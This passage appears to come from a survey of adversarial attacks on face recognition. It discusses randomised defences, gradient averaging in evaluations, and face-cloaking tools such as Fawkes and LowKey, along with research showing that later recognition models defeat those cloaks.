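The average hit rate does not show how much an attacker gains by trying again. One system might always accept the same half of the altered photographs, while another has a 50% chance of accepting each photograph on each attempt. Both have an average hit rate of 50%, but after five independent attempts, the attacker would get 50% of the photographs past the first system and about 97% past the second. An evaluation of a randomised target should therefore state how many attempts it allows.

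If the system averages the distances from several masks before deciding, most of the randomness disappears. With 25 independent masks, the standard deviation in the example falls from 0.05 to 0.01, so the first photograph again passes almost always and the second almost never.

A white-box attacker can average gradients over masks, much as DFANet accumulates them on a surrogate. An evaluation that uses only one noisy gradient per step may therefore overstate the defence's strength. Ren and colleagues call defences that rely on random gradients unreliable, because earlier work showed how to circumvent them.

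The researchers' own defence also selects patterns at random, so they tested whether it worked mainly by disrupting gradients. FGSM aimed at the whole defended system produced an equal error rate of 14.5%, compared with 6.8% for a transferred attack with input diversity. If disrupted gradients were the main protection, the transferred attack might have produced the higher error rate. Replacing the random selection with a fixed rule in the backward pass raised the error under PGD from 63.3% to 68.2%, so randomness accounted for only a small part of the protection.

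### Face cloaking

Transfer can also help people avoid being identified by face recognition systems. *Fawkes* (Shan, Wenger and colleagues, 2020) presents a tool that alters a person's photographs before they go online. If a company builds a recognition system from these "cloaked" photographs, the system associates the person with the wrong features. It should then fail to recognize them in ordinary photographs, such as images from a street camera.

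Like a FIM impersonation attack, Fawkes moves the embedding of one photograph towards that of another, using a feature extractor available to the user. The other photograph shows someone who looks very different and who does not have to appear in the company's data. The budget limits the visible change instead of the change to any single pixel. Unless the company uses the same extractor, protection depends on the cloak transferring to a different one.

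Shan and colleagues reported protection rates above 95%. In 2020 they also trained recognition models on cloaked photographs of themselves, using services from Microsoft, Amazon and Face++, and found that none of the models recognised them in uncloaked photographs. They acknowledged that protection weakens if a company obtains many uncloaked photographs, for example from friends or an employer. LowKey, a later tool, tries to improve transfer by using an ensemble of surrogates and blurred copies of the image. According to *Ulixes* (2020), its objective also includes a measure of visible change.

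The main objection is that a user has to choose the cloak before publishing a photograph and cannot change it after somebody has copied the file (Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues, *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, 2021). This gives the company an advantage, because it can keep the photograph and apply any model that appears later. When someone submits an altered photograph to an existing service, the attacker has the advantage, because the service has already chosen its model and the attacker can adapt to it.

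Radiya-Dixit and colleagues tested the cloaking tools Fawkes and LowKey on FaceScrub, which contains more than 50,000 photographs of 530 celebrities. In each trial, one person cloaked all of their photographs that the recognition system would store, and the system identified new photographs by finding the nearest stored embedding. They repeated the experiment with 20 people. Fawkes, released in July 2020, was ineffective against MagFace, a face recognition model from March 2021. LowKey, released in January 2021, was ineffective against a version of CLIP that the group had fine-tuned for faces. The developers of these models did not have to know about the cloaks to defeat them.

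A company that does not want to wait can use the cloaking tool itself. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues cloaked public photographs of other people and trained an extractor to recognise each person with or without the cloak. The resulting system identified all users with high accuracy. They could also detect cloaked photographs almost perfectly.

TALFW still affected commercial services in 2022, which shows that some stored perturbations remain effective for years. Cloaking is harder, however, because a cloak must work against every later model that a company might apply to the photograph. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues suggest that secret randomness, different for each user, might prevent a company from training against a cloaking tool, but the tool would still be vulnerable to better future models.
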